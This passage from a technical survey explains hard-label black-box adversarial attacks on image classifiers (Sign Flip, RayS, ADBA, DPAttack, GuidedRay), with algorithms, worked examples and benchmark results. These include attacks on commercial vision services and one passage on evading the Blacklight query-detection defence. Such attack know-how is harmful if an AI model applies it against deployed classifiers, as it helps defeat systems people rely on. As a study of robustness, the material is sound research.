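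However, a targeted attack can't simply start at a corner. Yuan and colleagues took ImageNet photographs and recorded only whether an image of the target class was brighter or darker at each input value. Moving along the resulting sign vector reached the target class in only 10.1% of cases, and in 0.5% when the reference image came from another class. Sign Flip instead starts from the target-class image itself and moves gradually towards a corner.

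### The sign match rate

To explain why random flips work, Chen, Zhang and colleagues define the sign match rate of two changes as the share of entries whose signs agree minus the share whose signs differ. It is 1 if all the signs agree, 0 if half of them do, and −1 if none do. If 60% agree, the match rate is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

A modest match with a good adversarial change is often enough to fool the model. Ilyas and colleagues gave a random 20% of the entries the sign of the true gradient and the rest random signs, for a match rate of about 0.2. With ε = 0.05, one step in this direction fooled the model on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that random corners with a higher match to a strong PGD perturbation tended to give the original class a lower probability.

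In a simple model where the margin is linear and every input value matters equally, the distance to the boundary in the direction of a corner is the minimum distance divided by that corner's match rate with the best corner. Raising the match rate from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the distance.

The attack also has more than one sign vector to aim for. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran targeted PGD from 100 random starts on each of 1,000 ImageNet images and compared every pair of results for the same image. For 87.8% of the images, even the most similar pair had a match rate below 0.1. For untargeted attacks, the figure was 82.5%.

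From this they assume that some good sign vector already matches the attack's current δ relatively well. A hundred examples per image can't establish that, because even the best match between a random vector and a million others would be only about 0.013 for a 224 × 224 image. A better reason to expect a useful match is that the current δ already fools the model, although at too large a size.

### Why most flips fail and the attack still progresses

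Suppose δ has ten entries and a match rate of 0.2 with some good adversarial change, so six signs are right and four are wrong. Flipping one entry at random has a 40% chance of correcting a wrong sign and a 60% chance of spoiling a right one. Flipping three entries improves the match only if at least two of them were wrong. Of the 120 ways to choose three entries, 36 include exactly two wrong signs and 4 include three, so the probability is 40/120, or 33%.

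In general, if δ has d entries, m of them have the wrong sign, and the attack flips k, the probability of an improvement is

P = Σ C(m, i) · C(d − m, k − i) / C(d, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and the sum runs over every i greater than k/2. The table gives this probability for large images.

| Current match rate | 3 entries flipped | 15 entries flipped | 151 entries flipped |
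|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 35% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 21% | under 1% |

Flipping 0.1% of the entries changes about three signs on CIFAR-10 but 151 on a 224 × 224 colour image. Flipping many signs at once is unlikely to help once the match is better than chance, which is a good reason to keep the flip probabilities low and to choose flips on a smaller grid.

Random flips alone would make the match worse. In the ten-entry example, each flip changes the match rate by 0.2 up or down, so the average change is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.04. The attack progresses because it rejects flips that stop the image from being adversarial, which are mostly the harmful ones. If it rejects half of the harmful flips and none of the helpful ones, the average change becomes 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.02. To make progress, it must reject more than a third of the harmful flips, and this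 share rises as the match improves.

The attack can use the label to detect harmful flips only if the image is close to the boundary. Deep inside the adversarial region, it would accept good and bad flips alike. The project step keeps the image near the boundary by moving it back after flips move it further inside. Chen, Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by recording the model's probabilities, which the attack does not use, during targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images. Every successful project step lowered the probability of the target class, while some successful flips raised it. The attack accepted 49.3% of project steps and 24.2% of flips.

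They also measured how the match rate changed during attacks on CIFAR-10, using a good adversarial change built by running PGD from the attack's final δ as the reference. The match rate rose clearly during each attack, but it would rise to some extent even in a random walk, since any path ends up closer to its own endpoint. Removing the flip step is a better test, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the untargeted success rate from 95.4% to 9.1% and the targeted rate from 99.4% to 0.2%.

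Failed flips matter little because each uses only one query. One Sign-OPT step takes about 285 queries, enough for 142 iterations of Sign Flip. At the acceptance rates above, those iterations would include about 70 successful project steps and 34 successful flips.

### Results on undefended models

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18 and the 953 images it classified correctly among the first 1,000 in the validation set. The perturbation limit was 0.031, and the query budget was 2,000 for untargeted attacks and 10,000 for targeted ones.

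| Attack | Untargeted success | Median queries | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 40.2% | 660 | 47.5% | 4,338 |
| Sign-OPT | 19.7% | 730 | 21.5% | 5,438 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.1% | 503 | 86.9% | 3,197 |
| Sign Flip | 95.4% | 282 | 99.4% | 1,246 |

*Medians cover successful attacks only.*

Sign-OPT's low success rate is unsurprising, because 2,000 queries allow only about seven of its steps. Boundary Attack was also at a disadvantage, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran its original version, which minimises L2 distance. HopSkipJump is the fairest comparison, because it has a version designed for the L-infinity norm.

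The ImageNet experiments used the same limit and allowed up to 20,000 queries per image in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, and up to 100,000 per image in targeted attacks on 200 images. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, Sign Flip and HopSkipJump had similar success rates, 98.2% and 96.1%, but Sign Flip needed a median of 1,288 queries and HopSkipJump 2,883. Success rates differed more in targeted attacks, where Sign Flip reached 99.3%, HopSkipJump 84.5% and Sign-OPT 2.7%. Targeted attacks on large photographs still took many queries, with a median of 19,380 for Sign Flip.

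Results on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 were similar. On Inception-v3, HopSkipJump's success rate fell to 19.4% in untargeted attacks and to zero in targeted ones, compared with 92.1% and 95.8% for Sign Flip. HopSkipJump succeeded on at least 96% of images in untargeted attacks on the other three models, so its settings may have been poorly suited to Inception-v3.

Choosing flips on the smaller grid helped less than the flips themselves did. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, it reduced the median number of queries from 26,208 to 19,380 and raised the success rate by less than a percentage point. On Inception-v3, it lowered the targeted success rate from 97.0% to 95.8%.

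Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial face-verification service from Tencent, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. With a looser limit of 0.062 and at most 5,000 queries, Sign Flip changed the decision for nine of ten pairs. HopSkipJump succeeded on two pairs and Sign-OPT on none. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the result shows that the attack can work on a deployed system.

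Success on undefended models is weak evidence of success on defended ones. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found in *RobustBlack* that even simple adversarial training stopped most of the black-box attacks they tried on ImageNet, at a limit about half as large.

Later comparisons on undefended models support searching signs at random. Zheng and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Sign Flip paper, ran untargeted L-infinity attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images. Random-search attacks generally needed fewer queries than those that estimate a gradient. Sign Flip and RayS quickly reduced the change to the image, while the changes made by OPT and Sign-OPT were still large after many queries. CISA, which uses a surrogate model, did best overall. The best random-search attack was RayS, which searches only the corners from the start.

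## RayS: searching directions made only of plus and minus ones

RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020, looks for the sign vector along which the decision boundary is closest to the original image. Like OPT and Sign-OPT, it minimises the boundary distance g(θ). It is designed for L-infinity limits, as Sign Flip is, but it considers only corners of the L-infinity ball from its first query, whereas Sign Flip moves gradually towards a corner.

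RayS is still a common baseline. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a standard benchmark attack on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. RayS reduced the robust accuracy of one of them, a vision transformer, to 49.8% with changes of at most 16 brightness steps.

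### From a continuous problem to 2^d candidates

OPT and Sign-OPT let θ point anywhere. RayS requires every entry to be +1 or −1, so the problem becomes

minimise g(θ) over θ ∈ {−1, +1}^d.

This leaves 2^d directions, about 10^925 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is far too many to try. But the attacker no longer needs a gradient. Flipping some of the signs gives a new direction, and the attacker only has to check whether the boundary is closer in that direction.

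A sign vector has an L2 length of √d, and Chen and Gu divide the vector by this length, as OPT does. A radius r along the normalised vector therefore changes every input value by r/√d, which is the L-infinity norm of the change. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so a limit of ε = 0.05 corresponds to r = 19.4. All sign vectors have the same length, so the one with the smallest r also gives the smallest L-infinity norm. Yuan and colleagues skip the normalisation and write the altered image as x0 + rθ, so r is the L-infinity norm of the change.

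Both versions leave out the limit on pixel values, which must stay between 0 and 1. The attack clips the altered image to this range, so a pixel that is already nearly white can't get much brighter.

### Flip, check, search

RayS starts with a θ of all ones and a best distance of infinity. Each trial then has up to four steps.

1. Copy θ and flip the signs in one block of consecutive entries.
2. Query the model once along the new direction, at the best distance so far. Chen and Gu call this the fast check.
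3. If the label is still correct, discard the new direction and move on to the next block.
4. If the label is wrong, use binary search between zero and the best distance to find the boundary. Keep the new direction if its distance is shorter.

In the first stage, the block is the whole vector. Each later stage halves the block size, so the attack flips the two halves in turn, then the four quarters, and so on. It stops when the change is within ε or the queries run out.

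The binary search queries the midpoint of its interval. If the model mislabels the image there, the boundary is at the midpoint or closer, so the midpoint becomes the new outer end; otherwise the boundary is further out, and the midpoint becomes the new inner end. The pseudocode in Chen and Gu's paper appears to swap these two branches. Suppose the best distance is 0.60 and the boundary in the new direction is at 0.40. The label at the midpoint, 0.30, is correct, so the printed version would discard everything beyond 0.30 and end with a distance close to zero and an image that the model still classifies correctly. The printed condition for starting a new stage is also wrong, but Chen and Gu's published code handles both correctly.

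In that code, the first trial flips the all-ones vector to all −1 while the best distance is still infinite. Darkening the photograph by an infinite amount and clipping the result makes every pixel black, so the model first classifies a black image. If the label is wrong, as one would expect for most photographs, the attack searches for the smallest uniform darkening that changes the label.

Each check takes one query and, if it succeeds, is followed by a binary search whose length depends on the tolerance. The published code stops when the interval for r is 0.001 or shorter, which takes 15 halvings from r = 19.4. For a 224 × 224 image, this locates the boundary to within 0.0000026 in L-infinity terms, over a thousand times finer than one brightness step. A tolerance of 0.001 in L-infinity terms would take at most ten halvings. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) also reports an average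 of ten for RayS in its experiments.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels and the search tolerance is 0.01 in L-infinity distance. The table shows the first three stages of RayS, using invented boundary distances and ignoring clipping.

| Block flipped | New direction | Its boundary distance | Fast check | Queries | Best distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels | (−, −, −, −) | 0.60 | wrong label at 1 | 1 + 7 | 0.60 |
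| Pixels 1 and 2 | (+, +, −, −) | 0.40 | wrong label at 0.60 | 1 + 6 | 0.40 |
| Pixels 3 and 4 | (+, +, +, +) | none | correct label at 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Pixel 1 | (−, +, −, −) | 6.00 | correct label at 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Pixel 2 | (+, −, −, −) | 0.25 | wrong label at 0.40 | 1 + 6 | 0.25 |
| Pixel 3 | (+, −, +, −) | 0.67 | correct label at 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pixel 4 | (+, −, −, +) | 0.43 | correct label at 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

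The seven trials take 26 queries. Without the fast check, each trial would need a binary search from 0 to 1, for a total of 49 queries. The saving grows as the attack continues, because improvements become rarer and most trials then take a single query.

These distances come from a linear margin, 1.2 − 1.4a + 0.9b + 1.5c + 1.0e, where a, b, c and e are the changes to the four pixels. The best sign for each pixel is the one that lowers the margin, which gives (+, −, −, −), the direction RayS found. With a linear margin, flipping a block shortens the distance exactly when the block was raising the margin overall, so a failed check is also useful because it confirms the block's current signs. Once the attack has a direction that reaches the boundary, a single pass over the individual pixels finds the best corner.

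### The same query as Sign-OPT, used differently

Cheng and colleagues had already used the fast check's query in Sign-OPT, but only to estimate a gradient. Each of Sign-OPT's 200 test queries tilts θ by only about 0.3° if σ is 0.005, and none of the tilted directions is a candidate for the next θ.

If the check succeeds, RayS adopts the direction it tested, so it needs no step size, line search, or choice of σ or q. Its turns are also much larger. Flipping a quarter of the signs turns θ by 60°, and flipping one in 256 still turns it by 7°. Chen and Gu describe the attack as having no hyperparameters apart from the query budget, although the tolerance of the binary search is arguably one.

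Small errors in the best distance also do less harm in RayS than in Sign-OPT, where they can reverse a recorded sign. An overestimate may let a slightly worse direction pass RayS's check, but the binary search then finds no improvement, so the attack keeps the old direction and only wastes some queries.

### Why RayS flips blocks

Chen and Gu first describe a naive version that flips one entry at a time. On a 224 × 224 colour image, one pass would take at least 150,528 queries, and each flip would change the distance only slightly. They therefore flip blocks of entries together, citing findings by Ilyas and colleagues and by Moon and colleagues that nearby pixels tend to have similar gradients. All their experiments use the block version.

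The published code flattens the image into a single list, so each block is a run of consecutive values rather than a square patch. For a photograph cut into 256 blocks, each block has 588 values and usually forms a strip about two and a half rows high in one colour channel. These strips capture similarity along rows better than similarity between rows.

Flipping a block works well only if most of its entries should have the same sign. If half should be positive and half negative, their effects largely cancel. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* calls this gain cancellation and reports that, among the largest 2% of gradient entries, runs of equal signs were on average only about one value long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. RayS can therefore set these entries correctly only once its blocks are very small.

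### What the local-optimum theorem guarantees

Chen and Gu call a sign vector a local optimum if no single sign flip shortens the distance to the boundary. They prove that the naive version returns a local optimum if it has enough queries, because as long as some single flip would shorten the distance, the next pass finds such a flip and the attack continues. The block version has the same guarantee because its blocks eventually shrink to single entries.

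A local optimum can still be a poor direction. In the four-pixel example, every single flip from (+, −, −, −) increases the distance, so the search stops at 0.25. Suppose the classifier is not linear and has a separate adversarial region at distance 0.05 along (−, −, +, −). Reaching it requires flipping pixels 1 and 3 together, since either flip alone increases the distance. RayS never flips this pair together because the pixels are not adjacent. It therefore returns a distance five times the minimum, although the theorem still holds. Restarting doesn't help because the attack is deterministic and would take the same path again.

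The proof also relies on the fast check never rejecting a better direction. Chen and Gu write that a direction that fails the check "can only be worse", but the ray may have passed through a small adversarial region closer to the original image, as in Sign-OPT's test. In that case, RayS discards a better direction.

On large images, the query budget runs out long before the theorem applies. Even if every check failed and took only one query, the search would still be flipping blocks of 19 values after 10,000 queries on a 224 × 224 image. On CIFAR-10, it cannot finish its first full pass of single flips before query 6,655.

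*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) gives a stronger guarantee for SignHunter, a score-based attack that searches the same set of sign vectors by divide and conquer. After a number of queries proportional to d, SignHunter does at least as well as FGSM, a white-box attack that moves every input value by ε according to the sign of the gradient.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* also tries to link RayS to FGSM. Its first theorem concerns sign vectors drawn independently at random, which is not how RayS chooses them. Even with the unknown constant in the bound set to 1, it would take about 15 trillion vectors to have a 50% chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. The second theorem covers the block version and is more relevant. It gives a lower bound on how well the final direction matches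 the signs of the gradient, but this bound falls with every poor choice of block. Gain cancellation makes such choices likely, so the theorem explains how RayS can work but doesn't show that it will work quickly.

### Results on undefended models

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The target models were small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 for ImageNet.

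| Model | ε | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.3 | 20.9% (2,617) | 62.8% (3,188) | 91.2% (154) | 100% (47) |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.031 | 31.0% (1,531) | 60.1% (1,649) | 99.7% (714) | 99.8% (344) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 14.2% (656) | 36.0% (2,434) | 19.9% (183) | 99.8% (296) |
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 21.9% (1,674) | 39.9% (1,625) | 23.7% (362) | 98.9% (370) |

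*Success rates for untargeted L-infinity attacks, with the median number of queries in brackets. Medians cover successful attacks only.*

RayS had the highest success rate on all four models. Its median on the ResNet-50 was 296 queries, about as many as Sign-OPT uses for a single step. HopSkipJump had a lower median on that model, 183, but this covers only the easiest fifth of the images.

At the tolerance in the published code, each accepted flip on a 224 × 224 image takes at least 16 queries, so an attack that succeeds within 296 queries has changed direction at most 18 times. It also cannot have divided the direction into more than 256 blocks, because the stages before the 256-block stage contain 255 trials. Half of the successful attacks on the ResNet-50 therefore needed only a coarse pattern of strips, each with at least 588 values.

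The comparison with Sign-OPT mainly reflects a difference in norms. Cheng and colleagues designed Sign-OPT to minimise L2 distance, and Chen and Gu point out that its weak results here do not conflict with its good L2 results. For example, if a change to a 224 × 224 image has random Gaussian entries, its largest entry is typically about 4.6 times as large as the entries of a sign vector with the same L2 length. When each entry is limited to 0.05 in size, the Gaussian change can have an L2 norm of only about 4.2, compared with 19.4 for a sign vector. Sign-OPT therefore has to get much closer to the original image in L2 before the attack counts as a success.

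HopSkipJump has an L-infinity version, but its ImageNet results in Chen and Gu's experiment look too low. It defeated only 19.9% of the images within 10,000 queries, whereas in the Sign Flip experiments it defeated about 48% on a ResNet-50 within 2,883 queries, under a stricter limit of 0.031. Later papers also report low rates at ε = 0.05. Wang and colleagues found 12.7% on a ResNet-50, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports 20.5% after 1,000 queries and 21.0% after 5,000. An attack that stops improving so early may have unsuitable settings, so these experiments probably overstate the advantage of RayS over HopSkipJump.

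The high success rate of RayS is well established. Wang and colleagues ran it on six ImageNet models, including a vision transformer, with the same limit and budget. It succeeded on 98.8% to 100% of the images, compared with 17.6% to 42.5% for Sign-OPT and 9.2% to 25.1% for OPT. Its median on the ResNet-50 was 721 queries, more than twice Chen and Gu's figure. Wang and colleagues used newer model weights, which may explain the difference, since the medians on the other five models were between 295 and 414.

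With very small budgets, RayS is much less reliable. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reran it in 2026 on 200 images and a ResNet-50. It succeeded on 16.5% of the images within 50 queries, 25.0% within 100, 51.0% within 200 and 89.5% within 1,000. This is partly because the boundary was at an average L-infinity distance of 0.52 along the starting direction, ten times the limit, so the attack spends its first queries reducing that distance.

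### Untargeted attacks and the L-infinity norm only

RayS is a poor choice for finding small L2 changes, because it changes every input value by the same amount, apart from clipping. Its changes to a 224 × 224 image at ε = 0.05 have an L2 norm of up to 19.4, whereas Sign-OPT reached a mean of 2.99 on a ResNet-50.

Chen and Gu tested only untargeted attacks, although their code also accepts a target class. Yuan and colleagues ran RayS as a targeted attack with 5,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 38.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 3.0% of CIFAR-100 images. On ImageNet it failed on all 1,000 images, even with a loose perturbation limit of 0.2.

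The difficulty in a targeted attack is finding a first direction that reaches the target class. Until RayS finds one, the best distance stays infinite, and every fast check in the published code queries an image whose values are all 0 or 1. Almost any such image is enough for an untargeted attack, which only needs a wrong label, but a targeted attack needs the model to assign a pattern of saturated stripes to one particular class among 1,000.

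## After RayS: cheaper comparisons, better starting directions and targeted attacks

RayS runs a binary search each time a new direction passes its check, starts from a direction that does not depend on the image, and rarely succeeds in targeted attacks. Three later attacks keep its search over sign vectors but each address one of these limitations. ADBA replaces the binary search with a comparison that needs fewer queries, DPAttack starts closer to the decision boundary and flips signs in a different order, and GuidedRay looks for a starting direction that reaches the target class.

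### ADBA: comparing two directions at the same radius

Early in an attack, the boundary is usually far beyond ε, so Wang and colleagues argue that measuring its distance precisely wastes queries. The attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. ADBA creates two candidate directions by flipping two neighbouring blocks of signs separately. It then queries both at the same radius r, the amount by which every input value changes. If only one candidate gets a wrong label, ADBA treats that candidate's boundary as the closer one.

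The first radius it tries is the best one so far, which starts at 1. What happens next depends on the two labels.

- If both labels are correct, ADBA discards both candidates.
- If only one label is wrong, ADBA adopts that candidate and records r as its radius.
- If both labels are wrong, r is too large to separate the candidates. ADBA halves it, then moves up or down as in a binary search until the labels differ. If the remaining interval is shorter than 0.002, it treats the candidates as tied and takes the first.

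The printed pseudocode makes two of these updates in the wrong order and can return a radius at which neither candidate fools the model, but the accompanying text describes the search correctly.

The four-pixel image from the RayS section shows how few queries this takes.

| Blocks flipped | Boundary distances | Labels | Queries | Direction kept | Recorded radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1–2, or pixels 3–4 | none, 0.40 | at 1: correct, wrong | 2 | (+, +, −, −) | 1 |
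| Pixel 1, or pixel 2 | 6.00, 0.25 | at 1: correct, wrong | 2 | (+, −, −, −) | 1 |
| Pixel 3, or pixel 4 | 0.67, 0.43 | at 1: wrong, wrong; at 0.5: correct, wrong | 4 | (+, −, −, +) | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, one query to each direction decides the comparison. The three comparisons take eight queries in total, while RayS used 26 on the same image. But in the last comparison, ADBA replaced the best direction, whose boundary was at 0.25, with a worse one at 0.43, because it had only established that the old direction's boundary lay somewhere within 1.

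ADBA never compares the winner with the direction it replaces, so it can move to a worse direction. When Wang and colleagues added this comparison, the mean number of queries on a ResNet-50 rose from 769 to 843, and the success rate fell from 97.9% to 97.1%. The comparison evidently takes more queries than it saves.

### Choosing the radius

The best radius r for separating two candidates is the median of the distances that are still possible, which is not always half the current radius. If each candidate independently has probability a of reaching a wrong label within r, the two labels differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This is highest, at one half, when a is one half, which is the case at the median. Each pair of queries then has an even chance of settling the comparison, so a comparison takes two pairs, or four queries, on average.

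The ADBA-md variant follows this rule, using a curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to distances from 100 ImageNet images. Most distances within the current radius are close to it, so the median of the fitted curve is about 0.73 times that radius.

The supporting argument is weak. The two candidates share all but two blocks of signs, so their distances are unlikely to be independent. Wang and colleagues also cite a statistical test as evidence that the two distances have the same distribution, but the p-value they report, below 0.000001, is evidence that the distributions differ. The measured average of 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair doesn't confirm the prediction of four either, because it includes pairs that the attack rejects after two queries. In practice, the rule still reduced the mean number of queries by 6% to 20% compared with halving.

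The main experiments used 1,000 images per model, ε = 0.05 on ImageNet and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Model | RayS | ADBA | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100% (470; 295) | 100% (237; 119) | 100% (198; 115) |
| ResNet-50 | 98.8% (1,244; 721) | 97.9% (769; 339) | 99.3% (686; 273) |
| ViT-B-32 | 98.8% (1,005; 414) | 98.8% (768; 221) | 99.8% (652; 202) |
| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 0.031 | 99.8% (813; 364) | 99.5% (607; 216) | 99.9% (482; 192) |

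*Success rates for untargeted attacks, with mean and median queries in brackets.*

All three attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so their query counts are directly comparable. ADBA-md roughly halved the median query count. It saves queries only on directions that pass the first check, because RayS already rejects a bad direction with one query.

### DPAttack: a starting direction made from the image

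ADBA still starts with a vector of all ones. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, builds its starting direction from the photograph, without querying the model.

DPAttack divides the image into small blocks, such as 8 × 8 pixels, and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. DPAttack measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block and adds random noise to each pattern in proportion to that variation. It then converts the result back into pixels and keeps only the sign of the change to each value. Coarse patterns vary most in photographs, so the resulting sign vector consists largely of patches with equal signs.

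On a ResNet-50, the boundary was at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.52 for the RayS start. DPAttack also uses about 15 queries per image to choose the block size on ordinary models, and about 25 on adversarially trained ones. It then compares the result with a second starting direction made from randomly coloured squares.

The paper explains the short distance with a theorem that the starting direction matches, on average, more than half of the gradient's signs. The theorem assumes that the noise is positively correlated with a stand-in for the gradient, and that this stand-in is close enough to the real gradient. If two Gaussian variables with mean zero have correlation ρ, their signs agree with probability 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, about 53% of the signs would match.

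But DPAttack draws the noise independently of the gradient, and every noise pattern is as likely as its opposite. Before the attack selects among candidates, the direction therefore matches half of the gradient's signs on average, as any symmetric random start does. A more plausible explanation is that patches with a single sign tend to overlap more strongly with the gradient, either positively or negatively. With 999 wrong classes, either kind of overlap may lead to a nearby boundary.

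The paper also argues that models are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in the image. The correlation was strong for the vision transformer, between 0.81 and 0.93, but only 0.03 for the brightness channel of the ResNet-50.

### Flipping runs of equal signs

DPAttack treats each run of consecutive equal signs in its starting direction as a unit. RayS and ADBA cut the sign vector into equal blocks, which would break up the patches in that direction. For example, cutting (+, +, +, −, −, +, +, +) into equal halves would separate the two minus signs, whereas DPAttack divides it into units of lengths 3, 2 and 3. The starting direction for a 224 × 224 image has about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs for block widths of 4, 8 and 16 pixels, respectively. The attack flips large groups of runs first and smaller groups later, comparing candidates at a shared radius as ADBA does.

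Two more theorems about this order assume that the gradient's signs form contiguous blocks and that the starting direction matches more than half of the signs within those blocks. The first states that, after any number of queries, flipping runs gives at least as many correct signs on average as flipping equal blocks. Its proof assumes that one of two neighbouring runs is always right and the other wrong, but both can be wrong, and flipping them together then gains more than flipping either one.

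The second theorem bounds the number of queries needed to find all the gradient's signs. For equal blocks, the lower bound is proportional to the sum of log₂(d/|B|) over the gradient's blocks, where |B| is the length of a block. For runs, the upper bound is proportional to the sum, over the same blocks, of the number of runs that overlap each one. For a block one value long in a 224 × 224 image, the logarithm is about 17, while typically only one run overlaps the block.

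However, as the RayS section showed, the largest gradient entries in convolutional networks change sign at almost every value. If two neighbouring values need opposite signs but lie in the same run, flipping the whole run cannot correct both. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DPAttack finds the gradient's signs 17 times faster.

### Which change accounts for the gain

The ablations are better evidence than the theorems. The table shows success rates on the vision transformer ViT-B-32 with ε = 0.05. The middle column gives results for DPAttack's starting direction combined with ADBA's equal blocks.

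| Query budget | ADBA | New start only | New start and flip order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0% | 29.5% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 35.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 200 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| 300 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 74.5% |
| 500 | 75.5% | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| 1,000 | 85.5% | 84.5% | 89.5% |

Up to 100 queries, the starting direction accounts for nearly all of the gain. From 300 queries onward, it adds almost nothing by itself, and the gain comes from the flip order. That gain still depends on the starting direction. A vector of all ones is a single run of identical signs, and with that start both flip orders succeeded on 75.5% of the images within 500 queries.

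The next table compares the complete attack with RayS and ADBA on a ResNet-50, using 200 images and ε = 0.05.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% (42; 40) | 22.5% (32; 31) | 55.0% (23; 20) |
| 100 | 25.0% (60; 57) | 49.5% (56; 59) | 66.0% (31; 20) |
| 1,000 | 89.5% (312; 226) | 93.5% (163; 97) | 97.5% (131; 36) |
| 5,000 | 100% (522; 263) | 100% (249; 102) | 100% (180; 39) |

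*Success rates for untargeted attacks, with mean and median queries in brackets.*

The last row is the fairest comparison of query counts, because every attack succeeded on every image. DPAttack's median was less than a sixth of RayS's, but its mean was about a third of RayS's, so some images still took many queries.

DPAttack also outperformed ADBA on commercial image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. At ε = 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, using about 20 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%.

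DPAttack also evaded Blacklight, a defence that looks for series of very similar queries, after the researchers added random noise to the attack's directions. Blacklight detected none of the noisy DPAttack runs, 76.5% of the DPAttack runs without noise, and every RayS and ADBA attack. But the researchers did not add the same noise to RayS or ADBA.

### Why an all-ones start seldom reaches a chosen class

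The experiments with ADBA and DPAttack cover only untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, RayS first has to find a direction that reaches the target class. Moving along the all-ones direction brightens a photograph until it is white, and there is no reason to expect the classifier to label any of the brightened images as the target class, such as "bus".

Flipping blocks helps little because the resulting directions are so similar. Until RayS finds a direction that reaches the target, every candidate is the same starting vector with one block flipped. Any two candidates therefore differ in two blocks, so with 512 blocks their cosine similarity is 1 − 4/512, or 0.992. Yuan and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.994 on CIFAR-10 and 0.961 on ImageNet. Within 10,000 queries, RayS found a direction that reached the target for 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images, 13.5% of CIFAR-100 images and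 no ImageNet images.

GuidedRay starts from an image that the model already assigns to the target class. It needs no surrogate model, unlike the attacks of Ma and colleagues. Each trial works as follows.

1. Alter the target-class image at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and enlarging it, or changing its colours.
2. Record whether each value of the altered image is higher or lower than in the original photograph. This gives a sign vector.
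3. Query one point along that direction, at the same L2 distance from the photograph as the altered image.
4. If the model returns the target class, measure the boundary distance and continue with RayS. Otherwise, discard the direction and try again.

The random changes matter because a single target-class image often gives a direction that misses the target class. Yuan and colleagues generated sets of 200 directions on CIFAR-10 and scanned each ray for the target class. At least one direction worked in 73% of the sets with very similar directions and 98% of the sets with varied directions, although the share of individual directions that worked was almost the same (38% and 40%). On ImageNet, 55% of the varied sets contained a working direction, compared with 6% for RayS.

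The test in step 3 checks only one point on the ray, so it can miss a direction that reaches the target class at another distance. Yuan and colleagues report that the test accepts 47.2% of the directions from unaltered target-class images on ImageNet, but their scan of 200 points along each ray found the target class for only 10.1% of such directions. Testing one point shouldn't succeed more often than scanning the whole ray, so the 47.2% may refer only to directions already known to work.

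### Results for targeted attacks

The main experiments used 1,000 images per dataset, a budget of 5,000 queries and one target-class image per attack. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on ImageNet, which allows easily visible changes of up to 51 brightness steps. The attacks targeted ResNet-50s on the CIFAR datasets and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. Bounce, like HopSkipJump, estimates a gradient at the boundary.

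| Dataset | RayS | HopSkipJump | Bounce | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% (1,664; 1,302) | 51.8% (2,556; 2,466) | 69.5% (2,568; 2,472) | 81.0% (1,628; 1,300) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.0% (2,288; 2,261) | 16.6% (3,225; 3,566) | 26.1% (3,139; 3,192) | 30.4% (2,287; 2,188) |
| ImageNet | 0% | 35.5% (1,654; 994) | 29.0% (1,452; 750) | 40.2% (1,169; 645) |

*Success rates for targeted attacks, with mean and median queries in brackets.*

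RayS is a weak baseline here because, unlike HopSkipJump and Bounce, it doesn't receive a target-class image. When Yuan and colleagues gave RayS a starting direction from such an image on CIFAR-100, it improved only a little, so most of GuidedRay's gain over RayS comes from trying many varied directions.

On ImageNet, GuidedRay led HopSkipJump by 10 percentage points after 3,000 queries but by only 5 after 5,000. HopSkipJump might overtake it with more queries, because even with 10,000 GuidedRay found a direction that reached the target class for only 42.0% of the images. HopSkipJump starts from the target-class image, so it always has such a direction. Increasing the number of target-class images to 30 raised GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet from 40.2% to 77.4%.

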